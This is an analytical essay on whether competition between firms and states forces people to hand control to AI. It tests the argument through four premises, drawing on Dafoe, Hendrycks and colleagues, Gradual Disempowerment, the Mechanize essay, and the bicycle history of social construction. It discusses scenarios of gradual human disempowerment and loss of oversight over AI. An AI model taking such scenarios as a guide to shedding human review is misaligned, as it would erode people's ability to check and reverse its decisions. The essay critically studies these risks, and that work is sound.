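# Constructivist critiques of technological and competitive determinism, and what they imply for claims that rivalry forces control over to AI

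## The claim that rivalry forces delegation, and what its critics deny

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Discussions of it usually start from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, split the remark into two claims and asked how far each was true.

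The first claim is that productive technology follows a roughly fixed sequence, so that no society reaches the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill. Heilbroner pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances look incremental in retrospect, and that scientists can often predict broad technical capabilities decades ahead. He thought that what people know and what they can make constrain the sequence. Hero of Alexandria designed a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy because no one could yet cast the large iron cylinders a useful engine needed with some accuracy. The second claim is that a given technology demands a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Factory hands, for example, had to work on site and by the clock, unlike medieval craftsmen, who worked at home and kept their own hours.

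Heilbroner hedged both claims. He said his evidence fell well short of proof, and he accepted that societies steer technology by what they reward. Manufacture with interchangeable parts, for example, appeared first in France and then in England, but was not widely adopted in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it and labour was expensive. He called his position a "soft determinism", after William James.

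Historians of technology have mostly moved further from Marx's remark. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, those who study the origins of technologies closely generally conclude that technologies are social products and can be controlled democratically. This conclusion is typical of constructivism, the view that social groups, interests and meanings shape which technologies people build, how they design them and whether anyone adopts them.

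### From machines to rivals

Competitive determinism, by contrast, holds that rivalry leaves firms and states no real choice but to adopt whatever performs best against rivals. It does not require technology to develop by a logic of its own. A competitive determinist can accept that a device's inventors had many other designs open to them, that their funders' politics decided which one was built, and that another society might never have thought of it. The claim applies only once the device exists and a rival has it. Even if a historian shows that the power loom took its form from quarrels between mill owners and weavers, a mill owner who is losing orders to a competitor's power looms is still under the same pressure to adopt them.

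So a refutation of technological determinism can leave competitive determinism untouched. To weaken competitive determinism, a critic has to address how much pressure the rivalry exerts, whether "performs best" has a settled meaning, or whether the rivals could agree to stop competing.

Heilbroner's essay connects technological determinism with competitive determinism. He argued that in a market system, market considerations largely governed both the start and the spread of technical improvements, so technology took on an "automatic" aspect and bore down on people as an impersonal force. He limited this claim to a period when technical change had been unleashed but the means of controlling technology were still rudimentary, and he expected the problem to last until public control grew far beyond anything that existed in 1967. On this account the compulsion comes from institutions, which people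 can in principle change. It is harder to say whether the same holds between armed states, which answer to no common authority. Allan Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism, which covers war as well as markets, holds that intense and prolonged competition makes societies evolve toward whatever wins it.

### Three things rivalry might force

A claim that competition will force AI on an organisation can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement arises because writers have different meanings in mind. A bank that lends to small businesses can serve as an example.

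Delegation of control means giving an AI system decisions that people no longer review or can no longer reverse. A bank can use AI for lending without delegating control. A system might read an applicant's accounts and estimate the chance of default, which a loan officer weighs with the rest of the file before deciding. The bank can go further and let the system choose the amount and interest rate and draft the letter, but send nothing until an officer signs. It delegates control only when it removes people's power to review or reverse the system's decisions. The system then approves, refuses and pays out within seconds, no one looks at what it decided, and after some years the bank no longer employs anybody who could judge a file without it.

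The boundaries are less clear than the example suggests. An officer who has to sign 480 drafts in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, and may no longer really be reviewing them. Conversely, a bank could let the system decide alone and still keep control, provided that staff audit a sample every week and have the authority and skill to reopen any case. Whether a person approves each decision is therefore an imperfect guide to who has control. It matters more whether people still check the decisions and can reverse them.

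Evidence about one degree of delegation does not apply to the next. If every bank that scores applicants with AI outperformed every bank that does not, that would be good evidence that rivalry pushes banks to use AI, but no evidence about whether a bank gains by getting rid of the officer.

### The argument in four premises

For rivalry to force delegation of control, as opposed to mere use, four things have to be true:

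1. *Advantage.* Handing control to AI improves performance against rivals.
2. *No alternative.* No arrangement that keeps people in control performs about as well.
3. *Survival.* The difference in performance is large and lasting enough to ruin those who hold back.
4. *No agreement.* Rivals cannot jointly hold back, and no authority can make them.

This report divides the argument into four named premises in order to test it. Its proponents did not set it out in this form, and they might well word some of the premises more cautiously.

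Rivalry forces the bank to delegate only if all four premises are true. If the advantage premise is false, perhaps because an unreviewed system makes expensive mistakes, the bank has no competitive reason to delegate. If the no-alternative premise is false, the bank can keep pace with its rivals by letting the system draft the routine decisions and giving its officers time for the hard ones. If the survival premise is false, a bank that doesn't delegate loses the customers who want an answer within a minute but stays in business with a thinner margin. If the no-agreement premise is false, a regulator can require every lender to have a person review refusals, so that they all bear the cost.

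All four premises are also matters of degree. They could hold in one line of business but not another, and those that fail today could hold in ten years.

The survival premise can operate through managers who see rivals pulling ahead and copy them, or through the failure of firms whose managers refuse to. In both cases, the firms that remain are the ones that delegated. Proponents of the argument therefore put little weight on what individual executives or generals want, and they can grant that every one of them would rather keep people in charge.

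### Two statements of the argument

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave one of the broadest statements of the case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They treated an "AI race" between companies and between militaries as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk, though they judged that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they described.

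The argument's advantage premise is that AI systems will do a growing range of tasks more quickly, cheaply and effectively than employees can. Its survival premise is that a company that chose not to adopt AI would probably lose out, as a clothing company with manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms. The loom comparison supports the claim that rivalry pushes companies to adopt AI, but not that it forces them to give up control, because a mill owner who bought power looms could still stop them.

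The argument that adoption leads to loss of control is made mostly through a hypothetical story about an "autonomous economy". People hand over simple jobs such as drafting e-mails, then other jobs with less and less supervision, and then firms automate whole departments to gain on their rivals. As AI systems deal increasingly with one another, business speeds up until humans cannot follow it, and ceding still more control seems sensible. In this story, the no-alternative premise becomes true only after earlier rounds of automation make it true by raising the speed at which everyone has to operate. In the military version, AI likewise speeds up combat until humans can no longer assess the battlefield and "must cede decision-making power".

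To illustrate the survival premise in war, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that leaders who believe restraint means a 99 percent chance of losing a war might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction instead. Both numbers are invented. The example shows how such a choice could look reasonable to the people making it, but it doesn't show that any leader has faced it.

The no-agreement premise appears in a second story, in which military leaders would prefer that all countries automated less but do not trust their adversaries to refrain. The authors treat this as a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off, and they consider a collective failure to halt such races the most likely route to an existential catastrophe. They recommend safety regulation, international agreements with verification, human oversight of important decisions, and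 possibly a joint international project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. These recommendations make sense only if people could make the no-agreement premise false, so the premise is best read as the authors' forecast of what happens if nobody acts.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are more explicit about control. They describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover or plotting by machines. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, which is the advantage premise. For the no-alternative premise, they argue that AI labour will probably operate too fast, and at too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee, and that companies which insist on strict oversight will probably be at a significant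 disadvantage against those willing to cede substantial control. This argument addresses the third degree directly, which the loom comparison did not. But it is a forecast, and the passage doesn't compare firms that kept oversight with firms that dropped it.

Their survival premise, stated without qualification, is that people who give in to the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually displace those who resist. They extend it to states, arguing that a country that relies on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to one that gives more power to AI.

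Kulveit and colleagues add most to the no-agreement premise. They dispute the reply that governments can restrain companies and voters can restrain governments, arguing that economic pressures spill over into politics. On their account, companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on swaying policy and public opinion, which weakens the bodies that might have restrained them. Between countries, if some forgo the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up in the states where people have the least power. Limits on AI's influence would therefore serve "mostly as stopgaps". Kulveit and colleagues still consider intervention possible and list many avenues for it.

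Rivalry is only one of the drivers of delegation in their account, so defeating the competitive argument would not refute their whole case. Governments may want AI administrators because these, if the government can control them, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Firms and workers may stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. Either could lead to delegation even without intense competition. The feared catastrophe also depends on the claim that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human labour, taxes and cooperation, which critics can dispute separately. Some critics have begun to question scenarios of this kind as a class. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share.

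### What the critics deny

One can accept all the constructivist objections and still agree that firms and states compete. Most of the scholars who raised them were writing about other technologies, and their work bears on AI only where it addresses one of the four premises of the competitive argument. Showing that people chose a technology and could have chosen otherwise is not enough, because the argument already allows for that.

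Scholars of social construction hold that different groups can see different purposes and standards of success in the same device, which calls into question what "performance" means in the advantage premise. Research on interests suggests that owners and managers often choose the technology that strengthens their own position and then say that competition forced the choice. Research on path dependence finds that small early events can determine which of several workable technologies wins, so an arrangement that keeps people in control might be missing from the market without being any worse. Belief may also create some of the pressure to delegate. Dotson (2015) draws on research into how people come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable. Rivals who are sure that a race is under way have less reason to seek an agreement. Historical refusal is the most direct challenge, since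 a society that rejected a useful technology and survived is a counterexample to the survival premise, at least for that technology and that set of rivals.

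## The case for competitive determinism

Determinism has a poor reputation among scholars of technology. To gauge this, the political scientist Allan Dafoe reviewed the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals in *On Technological Determinism* (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, 2015). Of those 60 references, 25 contained a judgement of determinism, and 19 of those judgements were critical.

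The sample is small, and it records a field's opinion rather than the evidence behind it. Dafoe thinks "technological determinism" has become mainly a term critics use to dismiss a claim. He defends a version of determinism based on competition.

### Selection by war and trade

Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, restated his view in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He accepts the old objection to determinism that technology merely opens a door and leaves people free to walk through it or not, but adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". In his account, many groups can ignore a new device until one group uses it to gain an advantage. The others then have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Some critics complain that such talk robs citizens of agency. He answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate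 idea of what is possible, so that they put their effort where it will last.

The 2015 article calls this theory military-economic adaptationism. It is a theory of selection, and selection needs three conditions, which the bank that lends to small businesses can illustrate:

1. *Variation.* Lenders differ in how they decide on loans.
2. *Unequal success.* The difference affects which lenders grow and which shrink.
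3. *Retention.* Lenders that do well keep their method, and others copy it.

The second condition makes the theory military-economic. Success has to depend on wealth or force, and the contest has to be intense enough and long enough for the differences to add up.

If the conditions hold, winning methods survive whether or not anyone likes them, and countries that started out very differently come to resemble one another because they face the same competition. A method can then spread even though it leaves everybody worse off. If every lender moves to instant decisions, for example, none keeps the customers that the first one gained by switching, but all of them carry the extra risk.

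Competition can shape behavior before anyone fails, because people anticipate what it would do to them and act first. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection". It makes the theory much more powerful, since few states disappear in any given decade but general staffs study one another all the time. It also makes the theory harder to test. An army that expects to lose without a weapon will buy it whether or not the expectation is right, so vicarious selection weeds out what people believe doesn't work, which may differ from what would actually fail.

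### Free drivers, predictable traffic

The theory is consistent with most of what constructivists have found. Dafoe argues that free choice at a small scale is compatible with determined patterns at a large scale, using traffic as an example. Each driver freely chooses when to leave and which route to take, and interviews would reveal reasons such as school runs, habits and a dislike of tunnels. A traffic engineer who knows none of these reasons can still predict roughly where the queue will form on a given morning.

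A historian who spends three years in the archives of one factory will find quarrels, abandoned designs and decisions that could have gone the other way. An economist who compares forty countries over a century may find that nearly all of them ended up with factories. The two findings are compatible. Dafoe concludes that constructivist and determinist claims can each be valid within limits, the most important of which is the scale of analysis.

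The traffic example also shows that a large-scale pattern may leave a lot undecided. The engineer's forecast assumes a given set of roads and charges, so it will be wrong if the city closes the bridge to cars. It also doesn't predict who will be in the cars. Similarly, a forecast that most banks will use AI to lend could be correct whether or not an applicant can appeal to a person, which is what matters for delegation of control.

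Dafoe treats military-economic adaptationism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which can also include constructivist theories as special cases. Under military-economic adaptationism, practices spread if they help organisations stay solvent or win wars, whereas constructivists report, roughly, that practices spread if professional bodies, regulators and customers approve of them. On this view, the two camps disagree about which of these selection pressures a particular bank or army faces, and evidence can bear on that.

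### Force fields and holdouts

The economist Heilbroner, whose 1967 essay tied the "automatic" appearance of technical change to markets, described the mechanism as an "economic force field". Prices can push firms in the same direction, whatever their owners think about progress.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr also claims that societies that hold out against a technology get "dragged along" by those that adopt it. But he is not a determinist about invention, and Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, cites him for the opposite view. According to Drago's *Technocalvinism*, Mokyr traces the Industrial Revolution to ideas and to the scientific societies of eighteenth-century Britain, rather than to coal or conquest. The two positions are compatible. Industrialisation might never have started, but once Britain had industrialised, its rivals might still have had little choice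 but to follow.

*Technological inevitability* (2008) sets out a milder version of determinism, in which a new technology makes new products or better farming methods possible, and people notice these opportunities and invest in them. The technology's spread can look inevitable even though nobody was under threat. This explains well enough why organisations use AI, but it does not support the survival premise, because people can turn down an opportunity and carry on as before.

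### How strong the pressure is, and how long it lasts

Much depends, then, on the words "intense" and "prolonged", and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose that banks which let AI decide loans without review have 1 percent of a market. The odds of the practice are its share divided by everyone else's share, so they start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that its competitive advantage multiplies those odds by a fixed factor, 1 + *s*, each year. The practice reaches half the market when the odds reach 1 to 1, which means they have to grow 99-fold. The number of years this takes is

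*t* = ln 99 / ln(1 + *s*).

A yearly advantage of 2 percent gives 4.595 / 0.0198, or about 232 years, and an advantage of 20 percent gives 4.595 / 0.1823, or about 25 years.

| Yearly growth in the odds | Years to go from 1% to half the market | Market share after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 1.3% |
| 2% | 232 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 94 | 3.3% |
| 20% | 25 | 49% |
| 50% | 11 | 99.6% |

In every row, competition favours unreviewed lending, and the practice takes over if nothing changes. But in the 2 percent market, banks that keep their loan officers still have more than 98 percent of the business after 25 years. They have several generations to improve their own methods or ask for a law. In the 20 percent market, unreviewed lending takes half the business within those 25 years, during a single loan officer's career.

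Interruptions in competitive pressure matter as much as its strength. If the 20 percent advantage disappears after ten years, perhaps because regulators start to fine lenders for unexplained refusals, the practice stops at about 6 percent of the market. If the advantage counts in only one year out of ten, reaching half the market takes about 250 years. The second case roughly resembles military competition, since armies may go decades without a major war. Armies can still adapt in peacetime by anticipating the next war, but only if their officers guess correctly what will bring an advantage in it. The standard example of pressure that slackens and returns is Japan, which by the usual account let its guns fall into disuse during a long peace, then reformed rapidly under the Meiji government once Western fleets threatened it.

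The calculation leaves out that a real advantage changes from year to year and that the firms that hold back may improve too. With three or four rival states instead of thousands of firms, shares don't move smoothly, and one lost war can decide the outcome. Growth in the odds is also not the same as a saving in cost. A bank that lends 2 percent more cheaply might gain on its rivals much faster than 2 percent a year, or hardly at all, and how quickly weaker firms shrink has to be measured from business data. Still, the gap between 25 and 232 years is a reason to distrust any argument that goes straight from "competition favours this" to "competition forces this". Dafoe's theory avoids this jump because its definition includes the intensity and length of the contest.

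### "The future of AI is already written"

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is among the boldest applications of this reasoning to AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and all three came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and Besiroglu co-founded in 2022, as Fortune reported. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

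They claim that, to a first approximation, physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay the water, rather than to the ship's captain people like to imagine. They conclude that the choice between AI tools that assist workers and AI agents that replace them is false, since somebody will build the agents.

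Their evidence starts with simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Their evidence also includes a modern case. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several catalogues of parallel discovery into a list of 1,546 cases. Kelly thinks the pattern suggests that inventors are close to interchangeable.

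The second kind of evidence is convergence between isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, street grids around public plazas, currency, the concept of zero and monumental stone buildings. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They draw a comparison with vertebrate and octopus eyes, which independently evolved much the same camera-like structure.

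They then argue that resistance to a technology fails whenever it matters. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press but did not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. They accept that regulation has held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. They also accept that nobody clones people, but say cloning would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage.

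The claim is narrower by the end. They say that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, although delay and regulation may be possible. This version is close to Dafoe's theory and to the bottom rows of the table.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Hall and Héroult's parallel discovery is good evidence that the process didn't depend on either man, but not that it would have appeared in any society. Both worked in industrial economies with the same published chemistry and the same demand for cheap metal. A catalogue of parallel discoveries also necessarily omits inventions that were possible for centuries but that no one made.

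In Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes his chart of more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 links between them. The chart supports Barnett and colleagues' point that inventions depend on earlier inventions. But the hourglass doesn't fit their claim that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks. Prerequisites limit what people can invent at a given time but don't determine what they will invent, and Fortier-Dubois thinks no one can extrapolate from the chart to the next big technology.

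Drago makes a similar objection using the wheel. The Maya built limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and people across Mesoamerica put wheels on toys, but none of them used carts. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, which Drago finds unconvincing because people can push wheelbarrows. He adds that Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC and that nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

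The Mesoamericans invented the wheel independently, as Barnett and colleagues say, but they didn't use it as other societies did. Drago cites the wheel to show that invention doesn't converge, but it is better evidence that use doesn't. That is more damaging to the competitive argument, because delegating control to AI is a matter of how people use a technology that already exists.

A competitive determinist can reply that Mesoamerican states were under no competitive pressure to adopt carts. They fought one another, but none of them had carts, so none had to match a rival who did. Once such a rival arrived from Spain, the old arrangement didn't last. This reply is fair, and it shows how much the determinist's argument depends on the presence of a rival. Competition between societies cannot explain why they converge if they are isolated from each other, so the Aztec comparison tests whether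 similar problems produce similar solutions but does not test competitive determinism.

### Does resistance only delay?

Drago also objects that no outcome could refute the theory. If a society goes without a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that the advantage wasn't decisive, and if the society adopts it later, they can say that the delay was temporary. The objection is right about their opening claim, which sets no deadline, but it is less convincing against the narrower one. They explain cloning by the decades a cloned child takes to grow up and become useful, and that reason doesn't depend on the outcome. The claim would be testable if its defenders stated in advance how large and how quick an advantage has to be before refusal becomes impossible, but they haven't.

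The replies differ in how much determinism they accept. Keller accepts a lot of it in *Water Above the Ocean*, arguing, for instance, that ploughing societies became more patriarchal than hoe-farming ones because ploughing rewards physical strength. But Keller points out that the Amish still farm in their own way, just as much of the world's water remains in lakes and glaciers, some of it miles above sea level and some frozen for over a million years. How a society reaches an outcome can matter too. In Keller's view, America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to leave the British Empire, but America left quickly, Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, and in India the change displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

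These examples are not equally strong evidence. The Amish are protected by a state with a modern army, so they show that a community can hold out when someone else absorbs the military pressure. The four former colonies differed in many ways besides their route to independence, so we cannot attribute all their later differences to the route. The comparison does show that "independence" was too coarse a description of the outcome, and "full automation" may be too coarse in the same way. Delay also matters in itself. China kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for centuries after the Silk Road opened, which is too long to dismiss as a mere delay.

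Ilija Lichkovski rejects more of the theory. *Human agency at stake* summarizes his position as the view that a few events and people have most of the influence on history, so the outcomes of technological development diverge instead of converging. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. That decision may have mattered more than most inventions of the decade. Lichkovski still needs to show that such shocks last, because selection can undo small disturbances. A nuclear war would have had lasting effects, but most decisions about which software to buy wouldn't.

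Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Mechanize's essay treats humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. He thinks societies might get better at acting deliberately, partly with the help of AI, and he sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. He gives no evidence that the first group is winning. Kulveit has himself argued at length that competition pushes people out of decisions. He accepts much of this pressure but thinks it can be opposed, so he disputes only Mechanize's no-agreement premise.

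### From who does the work to who has control

These replies don't rule out AI doing most of the work. The harder problem for Barnett and colleagues is that their evidence does little to show who would control AI if it did.

The Aztecs and the Spanish both developed kings, nobles and officials as well as stone buildings. This is the best support on their list for a stronger claim, since it suggests that similar conditions can produce similar structures of power. But the pattern is loose. Drago notes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states and organised themselves in other ways. Countries with much the same factories, telephones and jet aircraft have been governed by elected parliaments, single parties and hereditary monarchs. No historical convergence could show that societies tend to hand decisions to machines, because until recently no machine could make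 them.

By the time of Petrov's case, the Soviet Union and the United States had both built systems to detect missile launches, as a believer in convergence would expect. But the sensors did not determine whether a person stood between the warning and the response, which is what mattered that night.

Barnett and colleagues make a forward-looking argument using the example of cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in every room, whereas a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. This is a reasonable argument that replacing labour beats assisting it, once such robots work. But it concerns the labour of cleaning, and the company could still employ a manager who sets the robots' schedule, inspects a sample of rooms and switches off any machine that breaks things.

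Whether competition would remove the manager depends on how much money and time supervision takes. Suppose the robots clean 10,000 rooms a day and an inspector can check 100. Checking 2 percent of the rooms takes two inspectors, an expense the company would hardly notice. Checking every room takes a hundred, and a rival that checked none might then undercut the company on price. Where decisions have to be made within a second, extra staff wouldn't help, because review itself causes delay. So the pressure to drop supervision should vary a great deal with the kind of supervision and the speed of the business, and we can't learn about either from the room-cleaning example.

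The essay's discussion of nuclear power suggests when human control could survive. It argues that a society can easily restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. Supervised AI is a substitute for unsupervised AI. If it works about as well, the essay's own rule implies that people could restrain the unsupervised kind. If it doesn't, the essay's argument is much stronger, but the essay would have to show the difference, and its evidence compares automation with human labour, not unsupervised AI with supervised AI.

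Drago believes that people can build such substitutes on purpose. He proposes models that answer to individual users, narrow systems that excel in one field, and AI that small groups can run on their own equipment. His precedent is renewable energy, which governments and investors paid for before it was competitive. Large-scale production then made it cheap. He admits that his proposals are speculative, and he has a commercial interest in the first, which his company is working on. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, while customers may not see a loan decision that takes a day because an officer has read the file as equal to one that takes a second.

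Borrowers, shareholders and regulators may also disagree about which way of deciding loans is better. A borrower with a simple application may want an answer in a second, while one with an unusual business may want somebody to read the accounts. The bank's shareholders may look at cost per loan, and its regulator may look at wrongful refusals. Anyone who claims that competition selects the best-performing arrangement is assuming that one of these measures determines which banks survive.

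## The view that social groups decide what counts as a working technology

Somebody has to choose the measure by which one loan system, or one machine, counts as better than another. Sociologists call the study of how groups make that choice "the social construction of technology". Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out the approach in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* by applying a method from the study of science to machines. They admitted that the sociology of technology was still embryonic, and they developed their ideas mainly through one case, the bicycle.

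The method starts from a rule of symmetry, under which historians must explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way. N-rays, a supposed form of radiation announced in 1903, turned out not to exist. Under the rule, a historian can't attribute physicists' belief in N-rays to wishful thinking and their belief in X-rays to the fact that X-rays exist. For machines, the rule means that a historian can't explain a design's success by saying it worked better, and must instead explain how people came to regard it as working. *The Social Construction of Technology* (Klein and Kleinman, 2002) summarises the version in Bijker's 1995 book on bicycles, Bakelite and light bulbs. In that version, designers stop changing a device because the groups that matter accept that it works for them, not because it works in some objective sense.

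### Groups, problems and closure

A relevant social group, in Pinch and Bijker's terms, is a set of people or organisations that attach the same meanings to a device. It can be an army, a manufacturer or an unorganised set of users. Something counts as a problem with a device only if some group sees it as one, and groups that see different problems want different designs. Interpretive flexibility means that different groups can see different purposes, problems and standards of success in the same device. Pinch and Bijker applied the term to how devices are designed as well as how people interpret them, and they denied that any artefact has one best design.

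The flexibility ends with closure, when the groups stop arguing and the design settles. Klein and Kleinman describe two ways this can happen. In rhetorical closure, somebody declares, perhaps in an advertisement, that no problems remain, and the groups accept it. In closure by redefinition, people come to see an unresolved problem differently, so that it no longer troubles them. A programmer who calls a bug a feature is attempting this second kind. Neither kind requires anyone to fix the original fault.

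### From the high-wheeler to the safety bicycle

In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly. Without gears, as IMechE's *Revolutions that freed the masses* explains, the size of the wheel determined the speed. One turn of the pedals moved the bicycle forward by the circumference of the wheel, which is about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. Faster bicycles were therefore taller, and their riders had further to fall.

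The Ordinary's riders were mostly "young men of means and nerve", among them clerks, schoolmasters and dons. They rode it mainly for sport, so a bicycle that took nerve to ride suited them well enough. Convention kept women off the Ordinary and allowed them only tricycles. In 1885 a magazine's advice column told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church on a Sunday. Pinch and Bijker also count the "anti-cyclists", who never rode. One clergyman who toured by bicycle described people throwing stones at him and thrusting sticks into his wheels, especially in villages just after school.

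Manufacturers tried many answers to these problems at once. The Xtraordinary of 1878, the Facile of 1879 and the Club Safety of 1885 were "safety ordinaries", attempts to make the high-wheeler less dangerous. Lawson's Bicyclette had a relatively low front wheel and a chain driving the rear one, much like a modern bicycle. In the 1880s, some of the safety ordinaries were on sale, while the Bicyclette failed commercially. Linear histories nonetheless treat the Bicyclette as the modern bicycle's ancestor and the safety ordinaries as curiosities.

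Pinch and Bijker conclude that the stages that look successful in hindsight were not the only possible ones. The Bicyclette's failure is reasonable but not decisive evidence for this. They call the machine ugly and crocodile-like, and a good layout can fail in a bad first model. The failure shows that buyers in the 1880s didn't recognise the Bicyclette as the better design, but it doesn't show that an equally practical bicycle could have developed from the Facile.

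The chain also let a small wheel carry the rider as far per turn of the pedals as a large one, which no group could have achieved by changing its mind. If the chain turns the rear wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a wheel 0.75 metres across matches a directly driven wheel of 1.5 metres. A bicycle no longer had to be tall to be fast, so one design could meet both the young men's demand for speed and other people's demand for safety. Social groups decided which problems were worth solving, but the mechanics limited which designs could satisfy several groups at once.

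### How a cure for vibration became a means of speed

Small wheels shook their riders badly, even on good roads. At the annual Stanley Exhibition of cycles, nearly every maker of low-wheeled safety bicycles showed some device against vibration, usually springs in the frame, saddle or steering bar. The air tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop introduced to cycling in 1888, was another such device. The Public Domain Review's *Cycling Art* describes an 1889 book in which Scott called the tyre "one of the grandest ideas in the way of anti-vibration". But he worried that it would get cut and collapse, and he seemed keener on a flexible wheel rim.

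One reviewer of the Stanley Exhibition, who had not tried the air tyres, expected them to be hard to keep inflated and had heard that they slipped on muddy roads. He added that they spoiled the graceful look of a cycle, and that this alone would keep them out of general use. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university notes on the case, sporting riders had no great interest in a cure for vibration. Air tyres won over significant groups because they were faster, although speed was not the problem Dunlop had set out to solve.

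Pinch and Bijker therefore date the invention of the safety bicycle to the period from 1879 to 1898 rather than to 1884, the usual date. By 1898, "safety bicycle" meant a machine with low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond frame and air tyres, and nobody needed to list these features. Even so, manufacturers were still selling spring frames in 1896, when air tyres already did most of what the springs had done.

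Groups can settle on a design without agreeing on what makes it good. A racer could buy air tyres for speed while a doctor bought them to spare his back. Widespread adoption is therefore weak evidence that everyone agrees on what better performance means.

### "Better" by whose measure?

The advantage premise needs a measure of "performance", and constructivists hold that some group had to establish it. In 1889, there were at least three reasonable answers to whether an air tyre performed better than a solid one: one for cobbles, one for a race track and one for a muddy corner. Each answer was a matter of fact, but together they gave no overall ranking until somebody decided how much each one mattered.

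AI systems that write software raise the same difficulty. Suppose a company that sells payroll software can either let an AI system write and release changes alone or have engineers review each change first. The figures below are invented.

| Each month | AI releases changes alone | Engineers review each change |
|---|---|---|
| Changes released | 400 | 250 |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 5 |
| Changes an engineer can explain and answer for | 0 | 250 |

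A product manager who counts changes will prefer the unreviewed system. The engineers who are called when salaries are wrong will prefer the reviewed system, which causes a quarter as many faults. An auditor may care most about the last row, because someone has to explain the program's deductions to a tax authority.

One could try to combine the rows. Let every released change be worth one unit to the company, and let every faulty one cost it *c* units. The unreviewed arrangement is then worth 400 − 20*c* and the reviewed one 250 − 5*c*. They are equal when

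400 − 20*c* = 250 − 5*c*, which gives *c* = 10.

Releasing without review performs better when a fault cancels out the value of fewer than ten changes, and review performs better when it cancels out more. With the same AI system and the same engineers, releasing without review totals 320 against 230 for review at *c* = 4, but 100 against 175 at *c* = 15.

The value of *c* depends largely on people outside the company. A wrong payslip costs the company little if its contracts limit customers to a refund of the month's fee, but a great deal if customers can recover their fines and legal costs. Accountability might not be part of this calculation at all. If customers' auditors refuse software that no person can explain, the company can't sell the 400 changes a month that the unreviewed arrangement produces.

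A competitive determinist can reasonably reply that however much the product manager and the engineers disagree, the company will bear the real cost of its faults in the market. If it goes by the wrong measure, it will lose money until it changes its measure or closes, so the measure that counts is the one that decides who survives. This is right about a single company, which can't escape a liability rule by interpreting it differently. But the result still depends on the liability rule, which legislators, courts and customers can change. The dispute then moves from the advantage premise to the no-agreement premise.

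The constructivist objection works against the general claim that AI in control "performs better" unless whoever makes it names a measure of performance and explains why that measure determines survival. The objection is also weaker when a rival can impose the measure by force, although Donald MacKenzie's history shows that even missile accuracy was negotiated.

### Who gets to set the standard

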